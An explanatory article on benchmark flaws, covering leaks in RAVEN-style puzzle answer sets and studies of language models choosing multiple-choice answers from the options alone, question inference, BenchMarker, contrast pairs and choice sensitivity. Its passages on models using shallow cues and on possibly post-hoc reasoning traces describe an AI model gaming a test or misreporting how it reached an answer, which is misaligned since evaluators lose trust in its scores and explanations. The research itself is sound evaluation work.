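The program could have started from any of the eight candidates and produced the same set. For example, it could have started from the small white circle and changed its shape to a square, its size to large and its color to black. Comparing the candidates therefore cannot reveal which one the program started from.

A model could still learn that some values are correct more often than others. For example, in some puzzles the values in the first two pictures add up to the value in the third, so the correct answer tends to have a high value. Other puzzles use subtraction, which would cancel at least part of this effect.

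The scores of context-blind models suggest that little information remains. The table combines the results that Małkiński and Mańdziuk collected, including some for RAVEN-FAIR, another repaired version:

| Network, without the puzzle | RAVEN | RAVEN-FAIR | I-RAVEN |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet | 71.9% | 17.2% | 12.2% and 12.5% (two teams) |
| SCL | 94.2% | – | 12.2% |
| CoPINet | 94.2% | – | 14.2% |

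Małkiński and Mańdziuk regard the I-RAVEN scores as equivalent to random guessing. That is fair for ResNet and SCL, but CoPINet may do slightly better than chance. If Hu's group tested it on all 14,000 test puzzles, a guesser's score would have a standard deviation of only about 0.3 points, and CoPINet's 14.2% would be too high to be luck. But its chance-corrected score is only 0.02, compared with 0.93 on the original answer sets.

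### The weaker repair in RAVEN-FAIR

Benny's group made RAVEN-FAIR in the same year. Its program apparently starts with the correct answer, then makes each new option by copying a randomly chosen existing one and changing one attribute. The distractors can therefore resemble one another, not just the correct answer.

If the program works this way, the correct answer still tends to have more direct copies than the other options, because it has been in the set from the start. The second option must be a copy of it, the third is a copy of it with probability 1/2, the fourth with probability 1/3, and so on. The expected number of direct copies is:

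1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + 1/5 + 1/6 + 1/7 ≈ 2.6

Seven links each join a copy to its original, and each link has two ends, so the eight options have 14/8 = 1.75 links on average. The correct answer is therefore still more central than most options, though far less so than in RAVEN, where it had all seven links.

A model that could see the links but not which option came first would do best to choose an option in the middle of the network of links, meaning one whose removal leaves no connected group of more than four options. If two options qualified, the model would have to guess between them.

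The correct answer is the only such option if no group attached to it has four or more members. For each size *j* from four to seven, the probability that it has an attached group of exactly that size is 1/*j*. Two groups that large cannot occur together, since there are only seven other options, so the probability of having none is:

1 − (1/4 + 1/5 + 1/6 + 1/7) ≈ 0.24

There is a 1/4 chance that the correct answer has a group of exactly four and ties with one other option, in which case a guess is right half the time. The model's accuracy would be 0.24 + 0.125, or about 37%.

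A real model has to infer the links from the pictures. This is not always possible, because two options made by changing the same attribute of a third also differ from each other in only that attribute. Accuracy from this cue alone would therefore probably be lower than 37%.

ResNet scored 17.2% without seeing the puzzle, which fits this account. The leak is small, with a chance-corrected score of 0.05, but ResNet may have missed part of it, as it did on the original RAVEN. Małkiński and Mańdziuk recommend I-RAVEN over RAVEN-FAIR for this reason.

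The leftover cue doesn't seem to have inflated the score of MRNet, a network that Benny's group designed. MRNet scored 86.8% on RAVEN-FAIR with the puzzle visible, and 86.7% when Małkiński and Mańdziuk (2024) trained and tested it on I-RAVEN in *A-I-RAVEN and I-RAVEN-Mesh*.

### How the published scores changed

Some models that had done well on RAVEN with the puzzle visible did much worse on I-RAVEN, while others improved:

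| Model, with the puzzle | RAVEN | I-RAVEN | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoPINet | 91.4% | 46.1% | −45.3 |
| LEN | 72.9% | 41.4% | −31.5 |
| ResNet-18 | 53.4% | 40.3% | −13.1 |
| SCL | 91.6% | 95.0% | +3.4 |
| CNN-LSTM | 13.1% | 18.9% | +5.8 |
| WReN | 14.7% | 23.8% | +9.1 |
| NCD | 37.0% | 48.2% | +11.2 |

The drops are consistent with CoPINet, LEN and ResNet having relied partly on the central candidate. WReN scores each candidate separately, so it could not use this shortcut.

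Models with partial knowledge also score higher on the new answer sets, which may explain the gains. In I-RAVEN, a model that can work out just one of the three varied attributes can eliminate half the candidates and score 25% by guessing among the other four. Working out two attributes gives 50%, and all three give 100%. In the original example, a model that worked out only the colour would have guessed among five candidates and scored 20%. With both colour and shape, it would have guessed among three and scored 33%.

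A model could get roughly CoPINet's 46.1% on I-RAVEN by working out two of the three attributes and guessing the third, so that score is less impressive than it looks next to the 12.5% expected from random guessing.

Later networks scored much higher, with published results on I-RAVEN between 96.5% and 98.5% for DRNet, PredRNet and CPCNet. These scores also depend on how the networks are trained. When Małkiński and Mańdziuk trained 13 models under the same conditions, without tuning the settings for each model or adding altered copies of the training puzzles, CPCNet scored 70.4% instead of its published 98.5%. SCL scored 83.4%.

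The usual human score of 84.4% comes from the original RAVEN, where people could in principle have used the giveaway too. A network that scores 95% on I-RAVEN exceeds that figure, but the two scores aren't directly comparable because they come from different answer sets.

### Rules that the answer sets do not test

A model can get a perfect score on I-RAVEN without finding every rule in a puzzle. If all eight candidates are the same size, for example, the size rule cannot affect the choice. Puzzles with two groups of shapes have eight rules, but the three doublings change only three attributes.

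Małkiński and Mańdziuk dealt with this problem when they created I-RAVEN-Mesh, which adds a pattern of lines to each picture. They made sure at least one distractor differed from the correct answer only in its lines, so a model that ignored the lines could not tell the two apart.

Balancing the options also doesn't test whether a model can apply a familiar rule to a new attribute. A-I-RAVEN, from the same paper, tests this by leaving some combinations of rule and attribute out of training. In one version, colour stays the same along every row in training but follows other rules in the test. The model has seen those rules applied to shape and size, but never to colour.

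The table gives results for SCL and PoNG, a network from *Advancing Generalization Across a Variety of Abstract Visual Reasoning Tasks* (Małkiński and Mańdziuk, 2025). The last column gives the expected score of a model that guesses the held-back attributes and works out the others perfectly, on puzzles with one shape per picture.

| Attributes with new rules in the test | SCL | PoNG | Guessing only those attributes |
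|---|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary I-RAVEN) | 83.4% | 95.9% | – |
| Colour | 65.1% | 80.3% | 50% |
| Size | 65.6% | 73.5% | 50% |
| Shape | 49.5% | 59.4% | 50% |
| Colour and size | 40.8% | 44.7% | 25% |
| Colour and shape | 32.0% | 34.3% | 25% |
| Size and shape | 33.5% | 32.1% | 25% |

PoNG's 80.3% on colour suggests that it often transferred the rules. Its 59.4% on shape is much weaker evidence, even though it is nearly five times the usual chance level of 12.5%. The guessing figures are only a rough guide to the full test, which also includes layouts with more attributes. In those layouts, the candidates may not differ in the attribute that was held back, so having to guess it can lower accuracy less.

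Odouard and Mitchell (2022), in *Evaluating Understanding on Conceptual Abstraction Benchmarks*, tested for understanding in another way. They trained SCL and MRNet on five of RAVEN's seven layouts, then gave them new handmade puzzles about two ideas from the training puzzles. They could use the original answer sets because both models score each candidate separately.

| Model | RAVEN test puzzles | New puzzles about sameness | New puzzles about progression |
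|---|---|---|---|
| MRNet | 73% | 49% | 44% |
| SCL | 89% | 62% | 68% |

In one of the sameness puzzles that both models got wrong, the inner shape in each picture matched the outer one. Odouard and Mitchell concluded that the models grasped the general concepts poorly. They thought people would find the new puzzles relatively easy but had not yet tested this, so some of the drop in performance could be because the new puzzles were harder.

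### Language models and the arithmetic rule

Researchers can also give these puzzles to language models by replacing the pictures with numbers. I-RAVEN-X does this, and it also lengthens each row from three pictures to ten and allows up to 1,000 values for each attribute. It uses the same tree to make the candidate answers.

Llama-3 70B solved 74.2% of these puzzles at the widest range of values, yet it got only 0.4% of the attributes that followed an arithmetic rule right. The two figures are compatible because many puzzles contain no arithmetic. Each puzzle has three attributes, and two of them can follow the arithmetic rule, each with probability 1/4. Neither does in 56.25% of puzzles, one does in 37.5%, and both do in 6.25%. A model that handled every other rule perfectly and guessed whenever arithmetic was involved would score:

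0.5625 + 0.375 × 1/2 + 0.0625 × 1/4 ≈ 76.6%

A model could therefore solve about three quarters of the puzzles while failing at one of the four rules entirely.

Camposampiero and colleagues found that reasoning models were much better than Llama-3 at arithmetic, but much of the gap comes from a difference in how the models were tested. On the same puzzles, OpenAI's o3-mini got 60.8% of the arithmetic attributes right, and DeepSeek R1 got 65.8%. Both chose from the eight candidates, half of which have the correct value for any given attribute, so random choice gets 50%. Llama-3 had to produce the missing values itself, and a random guess among 1,000 values is almost never right. On a scale where random choice scores 0 and a perfect result scores 1, o3-mini gets 0.22 and R1 gets 0.32, which is still better than Llama-3.

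Choosing from candidates can also make it easier to satisfy a rule without applying it exactly. In one printed puzzle, a value falls by one from picture to picture until it reaches 27. Each candidate has either 26 or 55. A model could choose 26 just because it is closer to 27.

Reasoning models also struggled when the numbers were less clear. In *Can Large Reasoning Models do Analogical Reasoning under Perceptual Uncertainty?*, Camposampiero, Hersche and colleagues (2025) added ten irrelevant numbers to each picture and replaced each exact value with probabilities for several neighbouring ones. These changes lowered o3-mini's score on the long puzzles from 81.0% to 17.0%, and R1's from 82.8% to 23.2%. The two models had scored 86.6% and 80.6% on ordinary I-RAVEN.

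Both models are from early 2025, and newer ones may do better. On the abstract puzzles in *VRIQ* (2026), a different test that uses images, GPT-5.6 Sol scored between 67.3% and 70.9%, depending on how much it reasoned, while 17 less advanced models averaged 26.8%.

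## Are models exploiting flaws or working out the missing question?

Researchers agree that language models can often pick the right option without seeing the question, but they disagree about what this means for a test.

Chandak and colleagues blame the multiple-choice format. They argue that in ordinary use a model has to produce an answer itself, and many wordings could be correct. A multiple-choice item supplies a correct answer and several wrong ones, so the model only has to tell them apart. It can do this using any difference between them, even one unrelated to the question. On this view, any choices-only score above chance is a reason to doubt that the ordinary score measures what a model can answer.

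In their 2025 study of reasoning models, Balepur and colleagues reply that a good score from the options alone isn't always a sign of a flaw. Like a student who knows part of a subject, a model may be ruling out false options or working out what the examiner had in mind, and tests are supposed to reward that kind of knowledge.

The two groups could both be right about the systems they tested, because those systems differed. Chandak and colleagues trained a small model on the options, and it gives no reasons for its choices, so nobody can tell whether it ever reconstructs a question. The 2025 study used larger models that had no special training on the benchmarks' options and wrote out their reasoning.

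### Could the models have memorised the answers?

In their 2024 experiments, Balepur and colleagues began with a simpler explanation, which was that the models had seen the tests in training and remembered the answers. They wrote three prompts that gave the question but made the options useless:

- All four options were the correct answer, word for word.
- The letters A to D had nothing after them.
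- There were no options at all.

The model still had to give the letter of the correct option. Only a model that remembered the letter from the published test could do better than always giving the most common letter.

Balepur and colleagues tried this with LLaMA-2 70B, Falcon, Mixtral and Phi-2 on ARC, MMLU and HellaSwag. The models beat the majority baseline only once, and only slightly. The researchers found no strong evidence of memorisation but accepted that they couldn't rule it out.

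Their test detects only exact memory of an item, including the order of its options. A model that remembered the answer as "trees", but not as option C, would fail all three prompts. It could still do well when shown the real options, by recognising the word. The results therefore make it unlikely that the models were reciting letters, but they are weaker evidence on whether some answers looked familiar.

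### Guessing the question, then answering it

Balepur and colleagues next tested whether a model could reconstruct the question from the options, a task they called abductive question inference. Abduction is reasoning from an observation to its best explanation, which here is a question that would have those options.

In the test, the model first saw the options and wrote a question for them. It then saw its own question with the same options and chose an answer.

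A model could ignore its question in the second step and choose from the options alone, as before. To check, the researchers repeated that step with a random question from elsewhere in the test. This lowered accuracy in 11 of the 12 pairings of model and benchmark, so the models were making some use of the question, although part of the drop could come from random questions misleading them.

On ARC and MMLU, the two-step method scored about as well as asking directly for a letter. On HellaSwag, it did better for three of the four models.

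Similar scores could mean that a model asked for a letter silently goes through the same two steps. If so, the two methods should succeed on the same items. The researchers measured this agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when results agree no more than chance would predict and 1 when they agree completely. Kappa averaged 0.32, ranging from 0.15 for Falcon on MMLU to 0.46 for Phi-2 on HellaSwag. The methods' successes overlapped, but each method often succeeded where the other failed, so guessing the question was probably one strategy among several.

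The researchers then read some of the questions that LLaMA-2 had written for ARC. They took 50 items on which it had gone on to pick the correct option and 50 on which it had not:

| | Correct option picked | Wrong option picked |
|---|---|---|
| Questions that one of the options could answer | 43 of 50 | 41 of 50 |
| Of these, share that LLaMA-2 answered correctly | 98% | 90% |
| Of these, share that matched the original question in meaning | 42% | 0% |

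When LLaMA-2 picked the wrong option, it had usually written a sensible question and answered it correctly. It was just not the examiner's question.

The 42% amounts to 18 questions, so LLaMA-2 recovered the question in 36% of its 50 successes, though never word for word. Some of the other 32 successes must have been luck, but partly correct questions probably don't explain many of them. In another sample of 100 items, a person with access to Google answered LLaMA-2's questions. They always chose the correct option when the question matched the original, but when it was answerable but different, they scored 29.3%, slightly above the 25% expected from guessing.

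Balepur and colleagues concluded that question inference could not fully explain the choices-only scores and that artefacts might account for the rest.

### What newer models write when they may use any strategy

LLaMA-2 guessed a question because the researchers told it to. For the 2025 study, Balepur and colleagues let the models choose their own approach. The researchers then read the models' reasoning traces, the text a model writes before it answers.

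One researcher sorted the strategies in 180 traces for ARC items, 60 each from Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4 and Qwen3 235B. Some traces led to correct answers and some to wrong ones. The researcher identified five strategies, several of which could occur in one trace, and added a label for traces that didn't support the final answer:

| Label | Example |
|---|---|
| Recalling a fact | "Need energy to survive" is true of all living things. |
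| Eliminating a false option | Spiders eat insects, not grass. |
| Naming a pattern | Three of the options are non-renewable resources. |
| Guessing the question | It is probably about how to get reliable results. |
| Using a shallow cue | 1.5 is the "messiest" number. |
| Inconsistent | The model writes that it cannot make a definite prediction, then picks D. |

A second researcher independently labelled 20 of the traces and agreed with the first 93% of the time.

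Balepur and colleagues consider only the shallow cues a serious problem. They argue that the other four strategies use skills the test is meant to measure, or more demanding ones. The models used shallow cues in some traces but relied on the other strategies more often.

On ARC, traces with a shallow cue were significantly less likely to end in a correct answer. The researchers report the same for inconsistent traces, but the p-value in their table is 0.067, above their threshold of 0.05. When they repeated the analysis on MMLU, no strategy was significantly related to success or failure.

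Trying to guess the question did not predict success on either test, but guessing it correctly was strongly associated with success. Among the ARC traces that guessed a question, the guess matched the original in 83% of successes and 9% of failures. The figures for MMLU were 77% and 13%.

Part of this gap is almost inevitable. Current models answer most ARC questions correctly when they can see the question, so a model that has worked out the missing question will rarely answer incorrectly. The 83% is more informative because it means few correct answers came with a wrong guess at the question.

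If half the ARC traces that guessed a question ended in a correct answer, the model would have been right about 90% of the time when its question matched the original (0.83 / (0.83 + 0.09)). When the question didn't match, it would have been right only about 16% of the time (0.17 / (0.17 + 0.91)), which is worse than random guessing.

LLaMA-2 had to write a question for every item, while the newer models wrote one only when the options suggested one. The rise from 42% in 2024 to 83% therefore does not measure how much better models have become at working out the missing question.

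### When the answer may come before the question

A match between the model's question and the original does not prove that the model used that question to find the answer. The model could pick an option for a shallow reason and then generate a question that the option would answer. If that option were correct, the generated question would often be close to the original.

One trace in the 2025 study shows how hard it is to tell whether a model is exploiting flaws or working out the missing question. The options were oil, coal, trees and aluminium. The trace identified trees as the only renewable resource and aluminium as the only metal. The model chose trees because a question about renewable resources seemed more likely to appear on a test than one about metals.

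Balepur and colleagues present this as the model inferring the question, but it could equally be searching for the odd one out and using the likely question to break a tie.

The boundary between acceptable patterns and shallow cues is also unclear. The researchers accept noticing that three of four options are non-renewable as naming a pattern. Yet they call another model's choice shallow because it picked the only option that does not belong in a kitchen. Both models looked for a property that three options share. If a reader counted every search for an odd one out as shallow, more of the successes would look like flaws.

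The kitchen item asks what could best demonstrate an exothermic reaction, which is one that gives off heat:

| | Original options | Changed options |
|---|---|---|
| A | car engine (correct) | gas stove (correct) |
| B | refrigerator | refrigerator |
| C | frying pan | frying pan |
| D | glass bottle | glass bottle |

In the original version, A (the engine) is correct because it burns fuel. Gemini 2.5 Pro chose it without seeing the question because the other three objects belong in a kitchen. The researchers then replaced the engine with a gas stove, which also burns fuel and so is still correct. All four objects could now be in a kitchen, so the old reason for choosing A no longer applied. Gemini picked the glass bottle, on the grounds that the other three had to do with heating or preserving food.

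The change supports the explanation in Gemini's first trace. If Gemini had worked out that the question was about heat from a chemical reaction, the gas stove should have been at least as easy to choose as the engine. Instead, it looked for an odd one out both times.

The new item still has an odd one out, but it is now a wrong answer, so a model that uses the same strategy will fail. This is useful on one item, but if a designer did it throughout a test, models could learn to avoid the odd one out. The researchers offer the item as an illustration and did not measure how often such a change works.

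### Can the written reasoning be trusted?

The argument from traces depends on whether they reflect how the model reached its answer. Researchers call a trace faithful if it does. Balepur and colleagues ran three checks:

1. They compared each model's answers with and without reasoning. The models kept the same answer far more often than they would have by chance, so the reasoning did not greatly change their behaviour.
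2. They gave the traces to GPT-5 and asked which option the model had picked. GPT-5 was right more than 90% of the time, so the traces usually supported the answers.
3. They altered the options of 42 ARC items that the models had answered correctly. They duplicated the correct option, added a synonym of it, replaced it with nonsense or made it factually false. The models always either changed their answer or mentioned the alteration.

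In one altered item, the options were a proton, a neutron, an electron and an electron. The model pointed out the repetition, suggested that it might mark the intended answer, and picked the first "electron".

These checks could have exposed badly unfaithful traces, but a trace can pass all three and still be a justification produced after the model chose its answer. If a model picks an option immediately and then generates an argument for it, its answer will be the same with and without reasoning, and GPT-5 can identify that answer from the argument. The third check used changes that are hard to miss. A model whose traces mention a repeated electron might still leave out an option's length or cautious wording, which are the kinds of cue that trained classifiers use.

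The researchers call the traces "soft evidence" of how a model could have succeeded. They do not claim to have proved that the traces are faithful.

Written reasoning has only a small effect on the models' choices-only scores. Balepur and colleagues suggest that models may solve these items in similar ways with and without it. But if models get most of the score without writing out any reasoning, the strategies they describe may not be what produces it.

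A small training experiment fits that concern. The researchers trained one 3-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model to give the answer directly and rewarded another copy for reasoning that led to the correct answer. Both versions beat chance without the question, and the reasoning version did not do much better. A model of this size evidently doesn't need to write out the missing question to beat chance, though much larger models might work differently.

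The models may also have remembered some of the questions. No guessed question was identical to the original, but a model can remember a question without repeating it word for word. In their 2026 audit with BenchMarker, Balepur and colleagues found 38% of a sample of ARC items and 45% of a sample of MMLU items on the internet. The true shares are probably higher, since the automated search missed many items that people had found by hand. A model that has seen a set of options beside its question could recall the question rather than infer it. Comparing how often guesses match for items that are online and items that are not would help distinguish recall from inference.

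### BenchMarker's narrower definition of a shortcut

BenchMarker turns the distinction between shallow cues and question inference into a measurement. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4.5 Sonnet each see an item's options, reason step by step, choose an answer and then guess the question. GPT-5 also acts as the judge, comparing each guess, including its own, with the original question. BenchMarker counts the item as having a shortcut if, by a majority vote of the three models:

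- the models choose the correct option, and
- the question they guess does not match the original.

In one example, the options are styrofoam plates, motor oil, medicine and a soda can. A model might choose the can because it is the only drink, which would count as a shortcut, or because it infers that the question is probably about recycling, which would not.

Balepur and colleagues applied this definition to up to 1,000 items from each of 12 benchmarks. The table shows the results for seven of them. AQuA consists of maths problems, and PIQA tests common sense about physical objects.

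| Benchmark | Correct without the question | Correct, but guessed question did not match |
|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | 83% | 6% |
| ARC | 55% | 6% |
| MMLU | 49% | 9% |
| HellaSwag | 84% | 14% |
| PIQA | 88% | 20% |
| SuperGPQA | 27% | 10% |
| AQuA | 22% | 20% |

The average estimate across all 12 benchmarks falls from 48% to 13%. The researchers conclude that choices-only accuracy on its own greatly overstates how common shortcuts are.

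The drop on TruthfulQA is the largest, but more than 6% of the items may have a giveaway. In Turner and Kurzeja's example about turning water into wine, the options make the question easy to guess, but the "no" is still the odd one out. A model could pick "no" for that reason alone and guess the question afterwards. BenchMarker would still clear the item, because its definition exempts any item whose question the models can guess.

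BenchMarker's separate check for writing flaws supports this concern. One of its 19 rules covers correct answers that combine elements repeated across the distractors, which lets a test-taker find the answer by looking for what the options share. Such cues were widespread in only one of the 12 benchmarks, TruthfulQA, even though the same toolkit found few shortcuts there.

The order of the steps in BenchMarker makes the problem worse. The model chooses an answer before it writes the question, so a correct choice gives it an additional clue to the question. In the 2024 experiment, LLaMA-2 wrote a question before it chose an answer.

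The definition can also overcount shortcuts by including lucky guesses. AQuA has five options per item, so random picks would be right 20% of the time, usually without a matching question. Its two figures are 22% and 20%, so many of its apparent shortcuts may be luck.

A vote reduces this problem if the models guess independently. At least two of three independent guessers would be right on a five-option item only 10.4% of the time (3 × 0.2² × 0.8 + 0.2³). But similar models are likely to make similar guesses, so at least two would probably be right by luck between 10.4% and 20% of the time.

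### How reliable is the judge?

People do not always agree on whether two questions match. When a second researcher labelled 50 of the items used to check BenchMarker's judges, the two researchers agreed on 84%. GPT-5, the best of the 23 models tried as judges, agreed with the human labels on 82% of 271 items, with a kappa of 0.61. Always answering "no shortcut" would have agreed with the labels on 64%.

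The published scores also imply that GPT-5 missed about a quarter of the items that people had labelled as shortcuts and wrongly flagged about 13% of the others. We can't assume that these rates hold for each benchmark. If GPT-5 had wrongly flagged 13% of the TruthfulQA items that the models solved, that would be about 11% of the whole test, nearly twice the 6% that BenchMarker reported, so its error rate there must be lower. Still, a small percentage like that 6% is uncertain when GPT-5 disagrees with people on almost one item in five.

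### Do the flagged items raise scores?

If shortcuts inflate ordinary scores, one might expect models to do better on the items that have them. Balepur and colleagues tested this by giving ten models the complete items, with their questions:

| Group of items | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Correct without the question | 84.5% |
| Not correct without the question | 69.0% |
| Flagged as having a shortcut | 77% |
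| Not flagged | 77% |

The models did much better on items that BenchMarker's three models could solve from the options alone. This advantage disappeared once the researchers set aside the items whose questions those three models had guessed. Both results come from averages that count every item equally. When every benchmark counts equally instead, the models scored 73% on the items BenchMarker had flagged as having a shortcut and 77% on the rest.

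On TruthfulQA, the models scored 60% on flagged items and 78% on the others, but only about 25 items were flagged. SuperGPQA was the one benchmark where the models did better on the flagged items, with 53% against 47%.

These results are evidence against a large effect from the shortcuts that BenchMarker detects. They don't show that the effect is zero, because the two groups differ in other ways. A question that three strong models cannot guess from its options may be harder to answer because it is unusual or badly written. A shortcut could raise the score on such a question without lifting it above the average for the rest.

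The first two rows of the table are just as hard to interpret. Models may score 84.5% on the items in the top row because they use the options, or because the questions are easy and the same knowledge helps with or without them.

Removing the flagged items also did not change the ranking of the ten models. GPT-5 stayed first, though its average fell from 87.8% to 87.7%, and Claude 4.5 Sonnet stayed second. But when the researchers removed items that broke two or more of the 19 writing rules, Gemini 2.5 Pro rose from third to first and Claude fell from second to fourth. Removing the same number of items at random changed the order less. The researchers therefore consider writing errors the most urgent flaw to fix.

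An unchanged ranking is reassuring for anyone choosing between these ten models, but it is only weak evidence about whether their scores are too high, since a shortcut that helps every model equally would not change their order. The flagged items also made up only about 12% of the total, and any cue in the items that BenchMarker did not flag, including the odd ones out in TruthfulQA, was still there when the researchers recalculated the ranking.

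### Is guessing the question harmless?

Whether guessing the question is a problem depends on what the test is supposed to measure. An invented item might have the options Canberra, Sydney, Melbourne and Brisbane. Most people would guess that the missing question is "What is the capital of Australia?" Someone who then picks Canberra knows the capital, just like someone who saw the question, so the item still tests whether people can recognise the right answer.

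A multiple-choice test does not measure unaided recall. A person who cannot name the capital of Australia might remember it on seeing "Canberra" in the list, and the options provide that help whether or not the question is visible. Guessing the question therefore doesn't make the test a worse measure of recall, but it doesn't answer Chandak and colleagues' objection, because the model still never had to produce the answer.

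In other cases, guessing the question lets a test-taker avoid what is being tested. Suppose the options are cactus, water lily, duckweed and lotus, and the question is "Which of these plants is a xerophyte?" A student who doesn't know that a xerophyte is a plant adapted to dry conditions can still see that three of the plants live in water and one in the desert, guess that the question is about dry places, and choose the cactus. A judge might well accept that guess as a match, since it means the same as the original question. But if the examiner wanted to know whether the student understood the word, the correct answer gives no evidence of it.

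The same problem can arise when the skill being tested is reading the question. A long word problem in mathematics tests whether someone can turn a description into a calculation. Someone who infers the calculation from the options, as a reader could with the kilograms in the Ohio item, has done the arithmetic without interpreting the description.

Balepur and colleagues' defence is therefore strongest for short factual questions like those in ARC, where guessing the question and answering it takes much the same knowledge as answering it directly. It is weaker where the test-taker is supposed to understand a term, passage or problem in the question. BenchMarker would clear either kind of item if the guessed question matched the real one, because its judge compares the meanings of the two questions without checking what knowledge the guess required.

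## Do models rely on the options when they can also see the question?

A model that can answer without the question may still use the question when it is given. Experiments that change the question but keep the options suggest that capable models usually do. The options still help these models, partly because a model can work backwards by checking each option against the question. Choices-only accuracy cannot measure this use of the options.

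### Why the two scores cannot be subtracted

Suppose a model answers 90% of a test correctly with the questions and 55% from the options alone. Two very different models could produce those scores: one that ignores the question whenever the options seem to be enough to pick an answer, and one that always works from the question and uses the options alone only when the question is removed. The scores therefore don't show that the options account for 55 of the 90 points. On a new test whose options contained no clues to the answer, the first model would do much worse and the second about as well as before.

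A model that can guess a missing question, as with the Australian cities, may still use the question when it is there. Even Chandak and colleagues, who consider choices-only shortcuts a serious defect, accept that a model doesn't necessarily use them when it also has the question.

To tell the two models apart, a tester needs items where the options suggest one answer and the question requires another. In *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, Srikanth and Rudinger (2022) created 600 such items for natural language inference. They chose items that a simple model or a model without the context had labelled correctly, then rewrote the context so that a different label was correct.

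In one item, the hypothesis is that a little girl is riding her ox in a desert. The original premise put her in a green field, so the correct label was "contradiction". In the new premise, the ox carries her through the Sahara, so the hypothesis follows. A model that judged by the hypothesis alone would still answer "contradiction".

The researchers trained RoBERTa, a language model, on the ordinary data, which contained the giveaways. It scored 91% on the original SNLI test, and a version that saw only the hypotheses scored 70%. On the rewritten SNLI items, the full model averaged 73%. It did best when the label changed from contradiction to entailment (90%) and worst when it changed from neutral to entailment (42%).

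RoBERTa had clearly learned to use the premise. The giveaways may still have misled it on some items, although the rewritten items may also have been harder. Srikanth and Rudinger conclude that a high partial-input score is a warning that a model might be ignoring the context, but not proof.

Elazar, Paranjape and colleagues (2023) automated this kind of test in *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals* by replacing the premise with one from another item chosen at random. Two unrelated sentences should nearly always get the label "neutral". If a model answered "contradiction" before the swap and still does afterwards, it was probably ignoring the premise.

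Across ten datasets, including some with images, how much models relied on one part of the input depended mainly on the dataset. When the prompt contained more solved examples, GPT-3's accuracy on the ordinary test rose, but it changed its answer less often after part of the input was swapped. A model can therefore score higher while relying less on part of the input.

### Pairs of questions with the same options

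*Is Your Large Language Model Knowledgeable or a Choices-Only Cheater?* (Balepur and Rudinger, 2024) uses contrast pairs. A contrast pair is two items with the same options but different questions and different correct answers. For example, the options "ice" and "steam" could go with "What does water become when it freezes?" and "What does water become when it boils?" Swapping in a random question instead wouldn't work for most multiple-choice tests, because none of the options would then be correct.

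A model that uses only the options scores 50% on such pairs. Suppose it picks "ice" with probability *p*. It sees the same options both times, so *p* is the same for both questions. It is right about freezing with probability *p* and about boiling with probability 1 − *p*, which gives an average of:

(*p* + 1 − *p*) / 2 = 1/2

A strong preference for "ice" doesn't help, because the model loses on one question what it gains on the other. This assumes that the order of the options doesn't give the answer away.

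Balepur and Rudinger found their pairs in existing tests by linking two items if each one's correct answer resembled a distractor in the other. For example, an item with the answer "ice" and the distractor "steam" could link to one with the answer "steam" and the distractor "ice". The two correct answers then became the options for both questions. The wording didn't have to be identical, so "rain" could match "rainfall". A program represented the meaning of each option as a list of numbers and accepted a match if the similarity was at least 0.85 out of a maximum of 1.

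A question could link to several others, but the researchers wanted to use each one only once. They therefore used a maximum matching algorithm, which finds the largest set of links that have no question in common. If question 1 links to question 2, 2 to 3, and 3 to 4, the algorithm chooses the two outer links, because choosing the middle one would leave questions 1 and 4 without partners. From 7,611 questions in six tests of common sense and school science, it produced 410 pairs.

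Three doctoral students compared 50 of these questions with versions whose distractor was a random correct answer from the same test. All three found the distractors from the linked items more plausible.

The researchers then ranked 12 models, including versions of LLaMA-2, Mistral and Gemma, on the full collection and on the contrast pairs, with the questions visible both times. A model that owed its high rank to shortcuts should have ranked lower on the contrast pairs, but the two rankings were nearly the same. Kendall's tau, which ranges from −1 for reversed rankings to 1 for identical ones, was 0.88 with five solved examples in the prompt and 0.91 with ten. If there were no ties, the rankings differed on the order of only four of the 66 possible pairs of models with five examples, and three with ten.

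Balepur and Rudinger conclude that none of the 12 models owed its rank mainly to the options. However, the scores could all be too high even if the ranking doesn't change, which is also true when BenchMarker's flagged items are removed.

The method for finding pairs may also have excluded many of the items that were easiest to answer from the options alone. A question could qualify only if its correct answer resembled a distractor in another question, so questions whose correct answers had unusual wording or detail were less likely to be included. In the BenchMarker audit, models could answer most PIQA items from the options alone. PIQA supplied 1,838 of the original 7,611 questions but only 4 of the 820 selected.

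The pairs have two options, while the original items have up to eight. This probably didn't affect the rankings much, because the models ranked similarly on the same questions with all their original options. The researchers expect the result to hold on tests such as MMLU, where choices-only accuracy is lower, but they didn't test this. All 12 models are from 2024 or earlier and weren't trained to follow instructions, so the result may not apply to current reasoning models.

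### When the options suggest the wrong answer

Chizhov and colleagues found similar evidence when they removed the context from HellaSwag questions or replaced it with meaningless filler text. About 68% of the models' choices stayed the same, which the researchers treat as a sign that the context contributes little.

But a model that is usually right with and without the context will often give the same answer both ways, even if it uses the context whenever it is shown. With all four endings listed, Qwen 2.5 32B scored 92% with the context and 70% without it, so it must have given the same correct answer both ways on at least 62% of items.

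The items that a model got wrong without the context are more informative. If it keeps the same wrong answer when it sees the context, it may be relying on the endings. The published results show how often this happened:

| Model and method | Wrong without the context | Of these, same wrong answer with the context | Of these, correct with the context |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B, endings scored separately | 52% | 50% | 37% |
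| Qwen 2.5 32B, endings scored separately | 39% | 31% | 62% |
| OLMo 2 32B, endings scored separately | 34% | 26% | 68% |
| Qwen 2.5 32B, endings listed together | 30% | 10% | 83% |
| OLMo 2 32B, endings listed together | 50% | 10% | 82% |

When the two larger models saw all the endings together, adding the context corrected more than four in five of their errors. Llama, a much smaller model, repeated half of its wrong answers. Some of the repeated errors may come from flaws in the benchmark, since Gemini flagged 8% of the items as having more than one correct ending.

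### Choice sensitivity

Cho, So and Lee (2025), in *Choices Speak Louder than Questions*, tried to measure how much the options influence each answer. They split the score a model gives an option, usually its log probability, into two parts. The choice-driven part is the option's score when the question is blank, and the question-driven part is the change in that score when the question is included.

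They then compare the model's two highest-scoring options:

- Δchoice is the first option's lead over the second when the question is blank.
- Δquestion is the amount that the question adds to this lead.

An answer is choice sensitive if Δchoice is greater than Δquestion. The choice sensitivity of a model on a test of N items is:

(number of items where Δchoice > Δquestion) / N

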